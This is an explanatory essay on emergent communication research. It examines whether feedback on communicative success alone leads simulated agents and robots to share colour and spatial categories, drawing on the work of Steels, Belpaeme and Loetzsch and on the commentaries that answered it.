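# Does communicative success alone lead AI agents to share categories and ontologies?

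## What does the claim say, and how would one test it?

Emergent communication is the study of how artificial agents (simulated programs, robots, neural networks) come to share signals that nobody programmed into them. Researchers have the agents play many rounds of a simple game in which one agent must communicate something to another. Both agents adjust after each round, and the researchers examine the signals that result. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a review of 181 publications, traces the usual set-up to the philosopher David Lewis's signalling game, in which a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out from several.

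Suppose two robots have to agree on what "left" or "red" covers. Each sorts what its own camera records into categories. One might treat the whole left half of its view as left, the other only the outer quarter. Neither has a dictionary or can inspect the other's categories. They share only a word and, afterwards, some sign of whether the hearer got the right thing. According to a claim from the late 1990s, this can be enough for them to agree. If the robots repeat this exchange often and adjust to whether they understood each other, their words will come to match, and so, for the most part, will their categories.

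### Where the claim comes from

Software agents that cooperate need common conventions. When Luc Steels wrote *The Origins of Ontologies and Communication Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems* (1998), standardisation projects defined these conventions in advance and built them into every agent. Steels doubted that this could last, because he could not imagine worldwide agreement for every domain, new needs would keep arising, and a distributed system has no central point from which to update agents already at work. He proposed letting the agents build their own categories and words instead. No agent could inspect another's internal states or have an overview of the group, and agents could interact only locally.

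In this scheme, an agent favours distinctions for which it has a word that has worked, so those distinctions survive and the rest fall out of use. Steels held that agents building categories separately would end up with different sets, even in the same environment, and that this link between words and categories would make the sets more alike, though never identical.

The boldest wording of the claim came later, in *Perspective Alignment in Spatial Language* (Steels and Loetzsch, 2008). Robots in that study watched a rolling ball and described its movement to one another. Steels and Loetzsch wrote that communicative success is "the only measure that drives the coherence of perceptual categories and ..." in the population.

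A *category* here is a region of an agent's perceptual space that the agent treats as one kind. One robot, for example, had a category for values between 0 and 0.5 on the scale that records where the ball stopped from right to left. A person would call this category "ends right". An agent's *ontology* is the whole set of categories it uses to describe its world. Its *lexicon* is its set of weighted links between words and categories. The same robot linked "ends right" to the invented word "fupowi" with a weight of 0.5, and gave other links higher weights.

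In a *referential game*, a speaker sends a signal so that a hearer can pick one target from several items. *Communicative success* is the share of games in which the hearer identifies what the speaker meant, as judged by the game's own test. These tests differ, and none of the three described here compares the speaker's category with the hearer's. In Steels's 1998 game, the speaker points at the target before speaking, and the game succeeds if the hearer can decode the word into some description that fits the target and nothing else nearby. For the ball-watching robots, the hearer must know all the words and find that its interpretation is true of the latest event and sets that event apart from earlier ones. Steels and Belpaeme's *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (2005) uses a stricter "guessing game", in which the hearer has to point at one of several colour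 samples and the speaker checks the choice. A hearer choosing at random among four samples would still be right a quarter of the time.

### Two readings of "alone"

One reading of the claim, the *feedback reading*, is that success is the only feedback the agents learn from. No teacher supplies the correct categories and no controller coordinates the group. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, impose the same restriction on neural networks, which share only the symbols they exchange and the feedback on whether the exchange worked. This feedback is usually more than a yes or no. When a guessing game fails, Steels and Belpaeme's speaker points out the target, and Toquebiau and colleagues also reveal it to the listener, so the listener gets a labelled example from the failure.

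The *sole-cause reading* is the far stronger claim that communicative success alone leads agents to share categories and ontologies, with no contribution from similar senses, a common world, joint attention or the learning rules.

The ball-watching robots show how much that would exclude. They all describe a movement with the same twelve measurements, each scaled from 0 to 1, and form categories by cutting a scale into equal halves. They never needed to cut a half again, so every category had an edge at 0.5. The robots could not disagree about where "left" stops on its scale, and had only to settle which halves to use and how highly to score them. They also begin a game only when both see the ball and each other, and each registers that the other does too. This is *joint attention*, in which both agents attend to the same scene and know that they do. *From joint attention to shared symbols*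 (2026) treats it as a support for children's vocabulary learning, and offers a mathematical account of how it might help symbols become shared.

Learning rules are a less obvious candidate. After a successful game, the robots of Steels and Loetzsch raise the scores of the word–meaning links they used by 0.05 and lower the scores of rival links, which tie the same word to other meanings, by the same amount. Success triggers both changes, but the designers chose to have it lower the rivals' scores, a rule known as lateral inhibition. A robot that only raised scores would receive the same feedback, but its word–meaning links might develop quite differently. Spike, Stadler and colleagues (2017) rebuilt several models in a minimal common form and proposed, in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, that conventional signals need three things: agents must create and transmit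 information about what they refer to, the system must have a bias against ambiguity, and some information must be lost. Lateral inhibition is one way to build in that bias.

The researchers credited with the sole-cause reading probably didn't hold it. Right after their famous sentence, Steels and Loetzsch describe the feedback, in which every category and every word–meaning link has a score reflecting its past success. Their stated aim was to find which cognitive mechanisms are "necessary and sufficient" for spatial language. Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, also looked for necessary and sufficient prerequisites. Both searches would be pointless if success alone were enough. Steels and Belpaeme say outright that an agent's body, world and culture all constrain its colour categories. And if Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in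 *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, are right that several interacting pressures shape language, rather than a single process of optimisation, the sole-cause reading is false. It is still useful as a limiting case, because the distance between it and the facts is a measure of how much the other factors contribute.

### Four outcomes and their measures

Peters and colleagues note that utterances can be observed, while the concepts behind them are internal and hard to measure. Communicative success does not by itself show that agents use the same words, have the same categories, or have similar internal representations, so all four outcomes need separate measures.

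Suppose two robots, A and B, name colour chips on a hue scale from 0 to 100. A's two categories have centres at 20 and 80, and B's have centres at 30 and 90. Each robot puts a chip in the category with the nearest centre, so A's boundary falls at 50 and B's at 60. Both call the lower category "bado" and the upper one "kimu". Every scene contains one chip at 10 and one at 95.

For communicative success, Steels and Belpaeme score each game 1 or 0, average over an agent's last *n* games, and then average over the *m* agents:

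$$CS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} cs_i^{a}\right)$$

Here $cs_i^{a}$ is 1 if agent *a* took part in a successful game *i*, and 0 otherwise. The toy robots never misunderstand each other, so $CS = 1$.

*Conventionality* is the probability that two agents use the same word for the same target in the same scene. To compute it, Toquebiau and colleagues show one scene and target to all *N* agents, count how many utter each word *w*, call that count $u_w$, and take

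$$PC = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{w} u_w\,(u_w-1)$$

They then average over many scenes. With two agents, a single scene scores 1 if both use the same word and 0 if they use different words, so the toy robots score 1. In a group of ten where seven say "bado" and three say "tulo", the value is (42 + 6)/90, or about 0.53.

Success does not require conventionality. Suppose B starts saying "tulo" for the lower category, and both robots understand either word. Every game still succeeds, but conventionality is 0 whenever the lower chip is the target. Conversely, if both robots called every chip "bado", conventionality would be perfect, but the hearer would have to guess the target.

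*Category variance* is the average distance between the category sets of all pairs of agents, and zero means identical sets. For a population of *n* agents,

$$cv = \frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} D(A_i,A_j)$$

The distance *D* between two agents comes from matching each category of one agent with the nearest category of the other, in both directions, adding up the gaps, and dividing by the product of the two numbers of categories:

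$$D(A,A') = \frac{\sum_{c\in A}\min_{c'\in A'} d(c,c') + \sum_{c'\in A'}\min_{c\in A} d(c,c')}{|A|\,|A'|}$$

In Steels and Belpaeme's model, a category can have several weighted centres, and *d* also compares the two sets of centres in both directions. When each category has one centre with full weight, *d* is twice the distance between the centres. Each toy category is 10 away from its counterpart, so each *d* is 20, and *D* = (20 + 20 + 20 + 20)/(2 × 2) = 20. With only one pair of agents, the category variance is also 20.

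A variance of 20 means little by itself. If each robot had four categories, each still 10 away from its counterpart, the variance would halve to 10 even though no category would be better aligned. Steels and Belpaeme therefore treat variance as a relative measure, fit only for comparing populations.

The toy robots therefore have perfect success and perfect conventionality but different categories. A calls a chip at 55 "kimu" and B calls it "bado", but no scene contains such a chip. Adding one would not always expose the difference. If the robots see chips at 10 and 55 and A says "kimu" for the second, B correctly picks 55 because it is closer to B's own upper centre. The difference appears only when B has to speak, since both chips fall into its lower category and it has no word that separates them.

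The last measure suits neural networks, which represent each item as a long list of numbers and may have no explicit categories to compare. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, borrowed it from neuroscience. For each agent one computes the similarity between its representations of every pair of items (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors), which gives two lists of similarities, $s_A$ and $s_B$. The *representational similarity score* is the rank correlation between the lists. Where no values tie, it is

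$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{p} d_p^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

where *k* is the number of item pairs and $d_p$ is the difference between the ranks that pair *p* holds in the two lists.

Suppose network A represents three chips, red, orange and yellow, with similarities of 0.9 for red–orange, 0.4 for orange–yellow and 0.1 for red–yellow. If network B has 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 for the same pairs, the order is the same and the score is 1, even though the numbers differ. If B has 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, the top two pairs change places and the score drops to 0.5. Because the method compares only relations among items, the two networks can use vectors of different lengths. For the same reason, a score of 1 does not guarantee shared categories, since two agents can rank all the similarities alike and still draw the line between red and orange in different places. Bouchacourt and Baroni thought it reasonable to expect that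 agents who communicate successfully would develop converging representations. This is a hypothesis about how two of the four outcomes are related, and it has to be tested separately.

### Telling the readings apart

If the feedback reading is right, agents that learn only from communicative success should come to agree. A population with high success but low conventionality and high category variance would be evidence against it. The sole-cause reading is much stronger, since it implies that agreement follows success whatever else one changes about the agents.

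One test is to compare agents that communicate with agents that learn alone. Steels and Belpaeme also define a *discrimination game*, in which a single agent must find a category that fits one colour sample and no other sample in view. Their guessing game includes this task and adds a word and a hearer, so both groups can use the same simulated eyes and colour samples. Lower category variance among the agents that communicate would mean that communication contributes something. But if the solitary learners' categories also become more alike, then similar senses and a common world explain part of the convergence, and communication is not the sole cause. The two groups should have about the same number of categories, because variance shrinks as the number of categories grows.

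Another comparison removes one built-in ability, such as joint attention or the ball-watching robots' capacity to work out how a scene looks from the other robot's position. It could also remove *role alternation*, in which each agent both speaks and listens, using the same learned representations. Toquebiau and colleagues test this by comparing such populations with others in which half the agents always speak and half always listen. The feedback reading is compatible with any result here, since it concerns only what the agents learn from. If removing an ability ruins both success and agreement, the ability is necessary for playing the game, but the comparison doesn't show what drives agreement. The result is more informative if the agents still succeed but no longer agree. In one comparison, Toquebiau and colleagues hold success equal by training both kinds of population to 95% success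 before examining which symbols each agent uses.

Researchers can also change the training objective. The listeners in that model minimise a weighted sum of two errors,

$$L = \beta_p L_{pred} + \beta_i L_{imit}$$

The first term penalises a listener for failing to identify the target. The second is an *imitation objective*, which makes the listener more likely to produce the word it has just heard for that target. It applies after failed games too, so agents trained with it learn from something besides success, and their convergence only weakly supports the feedback reading. Setting $\beta_i$ to zero gives a fairer test, though the listener still finds out the target after each failure. The opposite test drops the reward for success and keeps the rest of the learning. If categories still became shared, success would be neither necessary for sharing them nor the only cause of it.

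## How does feedback on success align colour categories?

Steels and Belpaeme compared agents that learned colour categories alone with agents that also named colour chips to one another. The solitary learners became almost perfect at telling the chips apart, but each developed its own set of categories. The agents that communicated ended up with nearly identical sets.

### The Talking Heads experiment

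The colour study took its game from the earlier Talking Heads experiment, which Steels had described with Frédéric Kaplan. In that experiment, populations of up to 3,000 agents played a game in which a speaker named one object in a scene and a hearer had to find it. The agents could use an object's size, shape, brightness, colour or position, and nobody told them which mattered. Each agent categorised its measurements with a discrimination tree, which splits a range into parts and then splits those parts again, so broad categories came into use before narrow ones. The agents coordinated these categories over many games.

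Some pairs of agents communicated well for a while with quite different categories. One agent used "babodo" to mean the right-most object in the scene, while another used it to mean a bluish green. As long as the right-most object was bluish green, every game succeeded. The agents had to resolve the difference only when they met a scene in which the two meanings referred to different objects.

This kind of confusion could not arise in the colour study, because its agents saw only colour. In *Colour is a culturalist category*, the philosopher van Brakel (2005) objected that colour may itself be a cultural category, which these agents shared only because their designers had built it in. Steels and Belpaeme agreed that they had built it in, to keep the experiment focused. Their agents only had to settle where each category should lie in colour space.

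### Three accounts of shared categories

Steels and Belpaeme set out to compare three explanations of how people come to share categories such as "red".

According to *nativism*, people are born with the same categories, so a child learning to speak only has to find out what the categories are called.

According to *empiricism*, people are born with the same senses and ways of learning and grow up among similar things, so each person separately learns the same categories from the statistics of the world. On this view too, words label categories that people already share.

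According to *culturalism*, similar bodies and a similar world are not enough to give people the same colour categories, so people also use language to align them. A community could separate blue and green or merge them, much as it could choose to drive on the left or the right.

The culturalist account claims that naming helps to create shared categories, yet it seems that people must already share a category before they can name it. Steels and Belpaeme call this a chicken-and-egg problem and designed their model to show one way to solve it.

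### How an agent sorts colours

The agents looked at 1,269 Munsell chips, a standard set of painted colour samples. For each chip, an agent converted the measured spectrum of reflected light into the three coordinates of CIE L\*a\*b\*: lightness (L\*), position between red and green (a\*), and position between yellow and blue (b\*). CIE L\*a\*b\* is a standard model of human colour vision in which the distance between two colours is meant to match how different they look.

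A category is a small network of units. Each unit has a centre *m* in colour space and responds most strongly to colours near it:

$$z_j(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(\frac{x_i-m_{ji}}{\sigma}\right)^2\right)$$

The width σ is 10, so a unit's response is 1 at its centre, about 0.61 at a distance of 10, and about 0.01 at a distance of 30. A category's response is the weighted sum of its units' responses, $y_k(x)=\sum_j w_j z_j(x)$. An agent assigns a colour to the category that responds most. Since a category can have several units, its region can have an irregular shape.

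In the *discrimination game*, an agent sees four chips and succeeds if the topic, the chip it has to single out, is the only one in its category. It then strengthens the units of that category, each in proportion to its response to the topic:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \beta z_i(x_{topic})$$

An agent that fails because it has no categories yet creates one, centred on the topic. If it fails because another chip shares the topic's category, the next step depends on its record. An agent with a success rate below 95% creates a new category centred on the topic. A more successful agent adds a unit centred on the topic to the category that already fits it best. After every game, all weights shrink a little, so that unused categories fade. (Steels and Belpaeme multiply each weight by a factor whose default they give as 0.1. Taken literally, this would remove nine tenths of every weight after each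 game, although they describe the forgetting as slow.)

The *guessing game* builds on this one in six steps:

1. Speaker and hearer see the same four chips, but only the speaker knows the topic.
2. The speaker plays a discrimination game. If no category singles out the topic, the guessing game fails.
3. The speaker utters the word with the strongest link to its category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables and gives the new link a strength of 0.5.
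4. If the hearer doesn't know the word, the game fails and the speaker points to the topic. The hearer finds a category that singles out this chip, or creates one centred on it, and links the word to that category with a strength of 0.5.
5. If the hearer knows the word, it takes the category with the strongest link to it and points to the chip that fits this category best.
6. The speaker checks the choice. If it is wrong, the speaker points to the topic, and the hearer adapts its categories and its lexicon.

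Much of the learning comes from the pointing in steps 4 and 6. If the hearer has to create a category in step 4, it centres the category on a colour that the speaker has just placed in its own category for the same word. The new category therefore starts out inside the speaker's.

### Strengthening words and categories together

After a successful game, each agent strengthens the link it used by 0.1. The speaker also weakens the links between the same word and other categories by 0.1, and the hearer weakens the links between the same category and other words by the same amount. The ball-watching robots used this *lateral inhibition* too. After a failed game, each agent weakens the link it used by 0.1.

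Steels and Belpaeme found that the agents eliminated synonyms only with lateral inhibition, and words with several meanings only with the penalty for failure.

Success also strengthens the category, by the same rule as in the discrimination game, so an agent is more likely to keep and reuse a category that helps it to be understood. This solves the chicken-and-egg problem, because agents can name a category before they share it. The speaker names a private category, the hearer attaches the name to a private category of its own, and later games weaken the pairings that don't work.

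Three games between two new agents, C and D, show the process. To keep the numbers simple, colours lie on a single hue scale from 0 to 100 and each scene has only two chips. Each agent has a low, a middle and a high category, centred at 20, 50 and 85 for C and at 10, 38 and 90 for D. C has two words for its low category, "wabi" with a strength of 0.5 and "sulo" with a strength of 0.2, and D has no words yet. Every unit starts with a weight of 0.5, the learning rate β is 0.1, and weights do not decay.

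**Game 1.** The chips are at 28 and 88, and C wants D to find the one at 28. C says "wabi". D doesn't know the word, so the game fails and C points to the chip. Because 28 is closer to the centre of D's middle category (38) than to that of its low one (10), D links "wabi" to its middle category with a strength of 0.5. C lowers the strength of its own link to 0.4. The two agents now have the same word for different regions.

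**Game 2.** The chips are at 15 and 45, and C wants the one at 15, so it says "wabi" again. The unit in D's middle category responds with 0.07 to the chip at 15 and 0.78 to the chip at 45, so D wrongly points to the chip at 45. C points to the chip at 15 and lowers its own link for "wabi" to 0.3. D lowers the link between "wabi" and its middle category to 0.4. Steels and Belpaeme say only that the hearer then adapts its categories and lexicon. Suppose D treats "wabi" as it would an unknown word. Its low category singles out the chip at 15, so it links "wabi" to that category with a strength of 0.5. Suppose it also adds a unit at 15 to that category, next to the old one at 10.

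**Game 3.** The chips are at 22 and 60, and this time D speaks. Its target is the chip at 22, which falls into its low category, so it says "wabi". C's only category for "wabi" is centred at 20, so C points to 22 and the game succeeds. Both agents strengthen the link they used and weaken competing links.

| Link | Before game 1 | After game 1 | After game 2 | After game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: "wabi" – low | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
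| C: "sulo" – low | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D: "wabi" – middle | none | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D: "wabi" – low | none | none | 0.5 | 0.6 |

D's low category has also moved. Its weighted centre was at 10 before the second game and at 12.5 after it. In the third game, the unit at 15 responded more strongly to the topic than the unit at 10 did, so it gained more weight, and the centre shifted to about 12.6. The centre has now moved about a quarter of the way to C's centre at 20, almost entirely in the second game, which failed. Other starting numbers would change the proportions, but a failure followed by pointing can do more to align two categories than a success.

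In a larger population, the same rules create a feedback loop. The more agents use a word with a certain meaning, the more often it succeeds, and the more agents adopt it. Steels and Belpaeme compare this to ants returning from food, which leave a scent that draws other ants onto the same path.

### Learning alone, inheriting and talking

Steels and Belpaeme tested each of the three accounts in a simulation, mostly using populations of ten agents and contexts of four chips. They drew the chips at random from the whole set, so that the colours had no realistic distribution from which the agents could extract the same categories. They ran each simulation five times from different random starting points to compare separate populations.

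| Condition | What passes between agents | Category variance within populations | Category variance between populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual learning | Nothing | 9.22–9.83 | 10.14–11.25 |
| Genetic evolution | Inherited categories | 0.05–0.40 | 3.67–6.26 |
| Learning with language | Words and pointing | 0.30–0.55 | 3.83–6.08 |

In the first condition, the agents played only discrimination games. After 1,000 games they succeeded almost every time, while agents with randomly created categories would have succeeded about 26% of the time. The agents' category sets became somewhat more alike as they learned, but remained very different. Agents with the same vision, learning rule and colour chips can evidently develop many different sets of categories that work well.

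According to the table, solitary learners are slightly closer to members of their own population than to others, even though they have no contact with either. This is probably because the averages within populations include each agent's distance to itself, which is zero. The formula for comparing two populations averages over all pairings of agents, so when a population of ten is compared with itself, a tenth of the pairings match an agent with itself. Without those pairings, the average distance within populations would rise from about 9.5 to 10.5, close to the 10.8 between them.

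With language, the variance within populations was about twenty times lower, and about 90% of guessing games succeeded, far more than by chance. The failed games often involved borderline colours, which two agents can categorise differently even when their categories are very similar.

Part of this drop could be spurious, because category variance shrinks when agents have more categories. Comparing populations gives a rough check. With language, the average variance between populations was about 5.1, half of what it was among solitary learners. These populations never communicated with each other, so contact cannot explain the difference, but a larger number of categories could. Comparing variances within each condition is therefore fairer, and language still had a large effect on this measure. Agents that talked were about twelve times closer to members of their own population than to outsiders,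 whereas solitary learners were about equally close to both.

In the genetic condition, an agent's genes fixed its categories for life. Each generation played discrimination games, the more successful half survived, and each survivor produced one copy, possibly with a mutation that added or removed a category or a unit within a category. Although these agents never talked, their categories became at least as similar to one another as those of agents that did, because the population had inherited the categories of a few successful ancestors.

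Westbury and Hollis (*In the tiniest house of time*, 2005) pointed out that the design favoured this result because the populations were small, successful parents had fewer mutated offspring, and parents lived on alongside their children. Steels and Belpaeme accepted that their genetic model was extremely simple. They also ran a version in which survival depended on success in guessing games and each generation learned its words, and the population again came to share its categories.

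Communicative success is therefore not necessary for shared categories. Wachtler (2005), in *Interindividual variation in human color categories*, called the effect of language in these simulations almost trivial. Nothing in the model's colour space favours one set of categories over another, so "any kind of coupling will increase the similarity between categories". Steels and Belpaeme answered Wachtler's other arguments but not this one, and the genetic results support it. The language condition adds a coupling that works within a lifetime and between agents who cannot copy each other's categories. When the experimenters added new colours, solitary learners adjusted after about two dozen games, while genetic evolution took about twenty generations.

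Newcomers also acquired the categories through language. In a population of five, Steels and Belpaeme replaced one agent after every 1,000, 200 or 20 games with one that had no categories or words. The newcomers failed at first but soon learned the common words and their meanings. Communicative success held up as long as agents were not replaced too quickly.

Steels and Belpaeme also drew the stronger conclusion that agents must learn words and categories at the same time. They argued that agents that formed categories alone before learning words would have categories too different for communication. This is plausible given how much the solitary learners' categories differed, but they report no success rate for agents trained in that order. Comparing such agents with those that learned both together would have shown how much agreement on categories the game requires.

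### Colours from the real world

An empiricist could object that random chips make the test unfair. Real scenes contain many dull colours and few vivid ones, and this pattern might lead separate learners to the same categories.

Steels and Belpaeme collected 25,000 pixels from photographs of animals, plants and landscapes, and another 25,000 from photographs of streets, buildings and other urban scenes. For comparison, they drew a third set of 25,000 samples evenly from the Munsell chips. Agents played discrimination games with one of the three sets until they had 11 categories on average. The agents that saw natural or urban colours developed more similar categories than those that saw the evenly drawn chips, but clear differences remained.

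To check that the result did not depend on their own learning rule, the researchers repeated the test with a standard clustering algorithm that extracted exactly 11 categories for each agent. Natural and urban colours roughly halved the variance. Since every agent had the same number of categories, differences in that number cannot explain the halving.

The photographs made the categories only slightly more like human ones. The correlation with human colour categories was 0.615 for natural colours, 0.580 for urban colours and 0.562 for the random set. When the researchers simulated vision with L\*u\*v\* instead of the similar colour model L\*a\*b\*, the algorithm found noticeably different clusters in the same photographs.

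These tests may still underestimate how much the world itself aligns colour categories. Hampton (2005), in *Modeling category coordination*, objected that people see colours in things such as lemons, blood and sky, not in isolated pixels, and that the links between colours and things could help learners draw the same boundaries independently. Steels and Belpaeme conceded that studying colour alone is unrealistic, and that the structure of the world may play a larger role for biological kinds.

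### Why body, world and culture all count

Steels and Belpaeme conclude that three kinds of constraint shape the categories together. An agent's body determines which colours it can tell apart and what form its categories can take. The world makes some colours common and others rare. These two constraints still leave many workable sets of categories, and language leads a population to settle on one of them.

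The experiments support the three parts of this conclusion unequally. The evidence is clearest for language, because the researchers compared agents with and without it. They varied the world only for agents that did not talk, so the results don't show whether natural colours and language together would do more than language alone. All agents had the same body in the main experiments, and Steels and Belpaeme assumed that the body has an influence because, they said, nobody doubts it.

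In their reply to the commentaries, they also say that no single source of constraints is enough and that several must interact. Their genetic simulation complicates this claim, because it produced shared categories without any communication. They answer that evolution adapts too slowly when the environment changes. That is a good reason not to build robots this way, but it makes the need for several interacting constraints depend on how fast the environment changes.

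Several commentators asked how similar categories must be to count as "sufficiently shared". Steels and Belpaeme replied that they meant similar enough to communicate successfully. By this standard, agents that communicate successfully have sufficiently shared categories, however different those categories are, so the claim that success leads to sharing is almost true by definition. Category variance can test the claim because it is measured independently of communicative success.

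### Objections to the game

The journal published nearly thirty commentaries with the article. In some of the sharpest, commentators questioned whether the guessing game resembles anything people do with words.

Harnad (2005) argues in *Language and the game of life* that the simulations have the right components but combine them wrongly. An agent needs only a relative judgement to tell one visible chip from three others, but it must judge a mushroom in isolation to categorise it as edible. It learns to do this by suffering the consequences of its mistakes, such as a stomach ache. Harnad thinks language evolved because it lets people teach each other such categories by description, so that learners can avoid those mistakes. People wouldn't need language just to show which visible object they had in mind, because they could point to it.

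Steels and Belpaeme answered that they were not trying to explain the evolution of language. They also defended the game as something people do. Someone who says "don't eat the yellow ones" while gathering mushrooms is using a colour word to separate some visible things from others, and pointing is prone to error. This is a fair defence of the game, but Harnad's objection still limits the result. In the colour model, any set of categories that separates the chips is as good as any other, so agents lose nothing by giving up their own. Where using the wrong categories has bad consequences, agents might converge without talking, or have good reason to resist a popular but mistaken category.

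Vogt and Smith (2005), in *Learning colour words is slow*, objected that children receive little correction when they learn words. They cite an estimate that children needed more than 1,000 trials on average to learn "red", "green" and "yellow". Their agents got no feedback on whether a game had succeeded. The agents tracked which words went with which possible referents across many situations, and still developed a shared vocabulary. They learned more slowly than agents in a guessing game, and in unpublished studies their categories differed much more. Vogt and Smith counted this slowness in their model's favour because children also learn colour words slowly.

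In reply, Steels and Belpaeme distinguished correcting a word from noticing that communication has failed. A mother who asks her child for a cookie and gets a doll will try again, without anyone needing to correct the other's vocabulary. They also cited an earlier experiment with real robots, in which agents without such feedback formed categories but did not share them well enough to communicate. Both sides agreed that agents can learn words without feedback on success. They disagreed about categories, but evidence from both sides suggested that feedback helps there.

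Human data only partly fit the model. *Language impairment and colour categories* (Davidoff and Luzzatti, 2005) reported that English and Himba children both confused navy blue with purple before they learned colour words. Afterwards, the Himba children, whose language has five colour terms, confused navy with black, which has the same name in their language, while the English children confused navy with royal blue. A culturalist would expect this. But *Seeing and talking* (Kotchoubey, 2005) cited a study in which Russian speakers, who have separate basic words for light and dark blue, sorted blues and greens the same way English speakers did.

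The data in *Variations in color naming within and across populations* (Webster and Kay, 2005) differ more from the model, in which agents in one population agree almost perfectly and separate populations differ. Webster and Kay examined 110 unwritten languages, with an average of 24 speakers each. Speakers of the same language disagreed widely about the best example of a colour, while the averages for different languages were close together. Part of this contrast is expected, because averages always vary less than individuals. After allowing for this, Webster and Kay found that the hues people chose as best examples of red, green, blue and yellow differed between languages by about two to three times as much as chance would predict. Language groups therefore matter, but their speakers agree far less than agents in the simulated populations.

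Steels and Belpaeme called the variation among speakers of one language "very puzzling". They suggested that their model describes small groups whose members talk to one another repeatedly, such as a family, a school class or a team of architects, and predicted that colour categories would converge within such groups. They had almost no data to test this.

In *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, Jameson questioned giving every agent the same standard model of human vision, which determines in advance which lights look the same. Real communities include people with colour-deficient vision, who use colour words for distinctions they cannot see. Jameson argued that even fairly small differences in perception could change the outcome.

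Steels and Belpaeme replied with a new experiment by their student Joris Bleys. It compared five populations of 20 identical agents with five populations in which each agent's colour perception differed at random. The variation had a standard deviation of 10 on each of the three colour dimensions, as large as the width of a category unit. Category variance, which measures how far apart the agents' categories are, was 3.18 in the uniform populations and about twice that, 6.45, in the mixed ones, yet communicative success rose in the same way in both. Steels and Belpaeme do not explain why even the lower figure is far above the 0.30 to 0.55 of the main experiment, so only the comparison between the two kinds of population is reliable.

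## What if the agents do not perceive the same thing?

In the colour study, all agents saw the same chips through the same simulated eyes, except in Bleys's mixed populations, where colour perception varied at random. Robots in a room can differ far more in what they perceive. If two robots face each other with a ball between them, one sees the ball roll to the right when the other sees it roll to the left.

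### One camera or two

Steels and Loetzsch studied this problem with populations of five agents, which were programs that took turns controlling two Sony robot dogs called AIBOs. The robots wandered around a room until both saw an orange ball and each other. An experimenter then pushed the ball with a stick, and each robot recorded where the ball started and stopped. One agent described the movement in a word or two, and the other checked whether the description fitted.

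To choose a description, the speaker compared the latest movement with earlier ones on each of its twelve measurements, called feature channels. It preferred the channel on which the latest movement stood out most. Each channel had its own discrimination tree, like those in the Talking Heads experiment. In game 4,116, the movement stood out most in how far left or right the ball had stopped, so the speaker chose "ends right".

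The topic in this game was always the latest movement, which both robots had just watched, so neither pointed to it. A hearer that didn't know a word worked out its own description of the movement and linked the word to that.

The researchers compared three conditions, the first of them over ten runs of 5,000 games each.

| Condition | What an agent perceives | Communicative success |
|---|---|---|
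| Shared camera | The same view as its partner | About 90% |
| Separate cameras | Its own view only | Below 10% |
| Separate cameras with perspective transformation | Its own view and an estimate of its partner's | About 90% |

The feedback rule always moved scores up or down by 0.05, so the large differences in success must come from what the agents perceived and could work out.

Separate cameras could make the game fail. Suppose the robots face each other, and the speaker uses a new word for "ends right". The hearer saw the ball end on its left, so it links the word to "ends left". In the next game, the robots stand side by side and both see the ball end on the right. The speaker uses the word again, the hearer finds that "ends left" is false, and the game fails. No fixed translation works for long because the robots move around. If they always faced each other, the hearer could simply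 learn the word with the opposite meaning.

### Seeing from the other side

In the third condition, each robot estimated where the other stood and calculated how the scene would look from there. In two dimensions, this takes a subtraction and a rotation. If the other robot is at position *p* and has turned by an angle θ relative to the first, a ball at position *b* appears to it at

$$b' = R(-\theta)\,(b-p)$$

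where *R* stands for a rotation. Suppose the ball stops 50 cm in front of robot A and 90 cm to its right, while robot B stands 150 cm in front of A and faces it. For B, the ball is then 100 cm ahead and 90 cm to the left. The real robots had only noisy estimates of all these positions, so their picture of the other's view was never exact.

The speaker used both viewpoints to choose its description. In game 4,116, it chose "ends right" from its own viewpoint, which scored 0.393, over "moves forward" from the hearer's, which scored 0.363. The hearer tried possible meanings from both viewpoints until one made sense. Having two chances to find a match makes the test of success more lenient, but doubling a rate of under 10% would still leave it under 20%, far below 90%.

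In another condition, the speaker also had to express whose viewpoint it was using, and the agents invented words for "from my side" and "from your side". The hearer then had to calculate much less. Success was somewhat lower over the same number of games, because the agents had more words to agree on, but it reached a similar level in longer runs.

The robots with separate cameras had joint attention and feedback on success but still failed, so the sole-cause reading of "alone" is wrong for them. They needed either the same view or a way to calculate each other's view, and the designers had built in that calculation. The feedback reading still holds, because the agents used only success to decide which words and categories to keep.

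The comparison provides less evidence about what makes categories alike. In the separate-camera condition, success was below 10%, so the agents had hardly any successes to learn from. The condition therefore shows what success requires, but not how it affects categories. Steels and Loetzsch report success rates, lexicon sizes and the hearer's effort, but they do not report how similar the agents' ontologies became.

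### A success with two meanings

A log of 21 consecutive games, numbered 5,000 to 5,020, gives a glimpse of what the agents meant. It comes from the condition with words for viewpoints. Sixteen games succeeded, and in three of those the speaker and the hearer had different categories in mind. The word "ganagu" appears in five games:

| Game | Speaker meant | Hearer understood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
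| 5,004 | Moves rightward | No interpretation | Failure |
| 5,008 | Moves rightward | Ends right | Success |
| 5,010 | Moves rightward | No interpretation | Failure |
| 5,015 | Ends right | Moves rightward | Success |
| 5,018 | Ends right | Ends right | Success |

In game 5,015, the ball moved rightward and ended on the right. The hearer's interpretation was therefore true of this movement and set it apart from earlier ones, which was all the game required. This success made the two agents more certain of different meanings. Under the feedback rule, the speaker strengthened its link between "ganagu" and "ends right", and the hearer strengthened its link between the word and "moves rightward". If either agent also had the other's meaning for the word, it weakened that link.

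Only an unusual movement, such as a ball rolling right from the far left and stopping before the middle, could expose the difference. Twenty-one games are too few to show how common such mismatches were, but they show that mismatches can occur even when the success rate is high.

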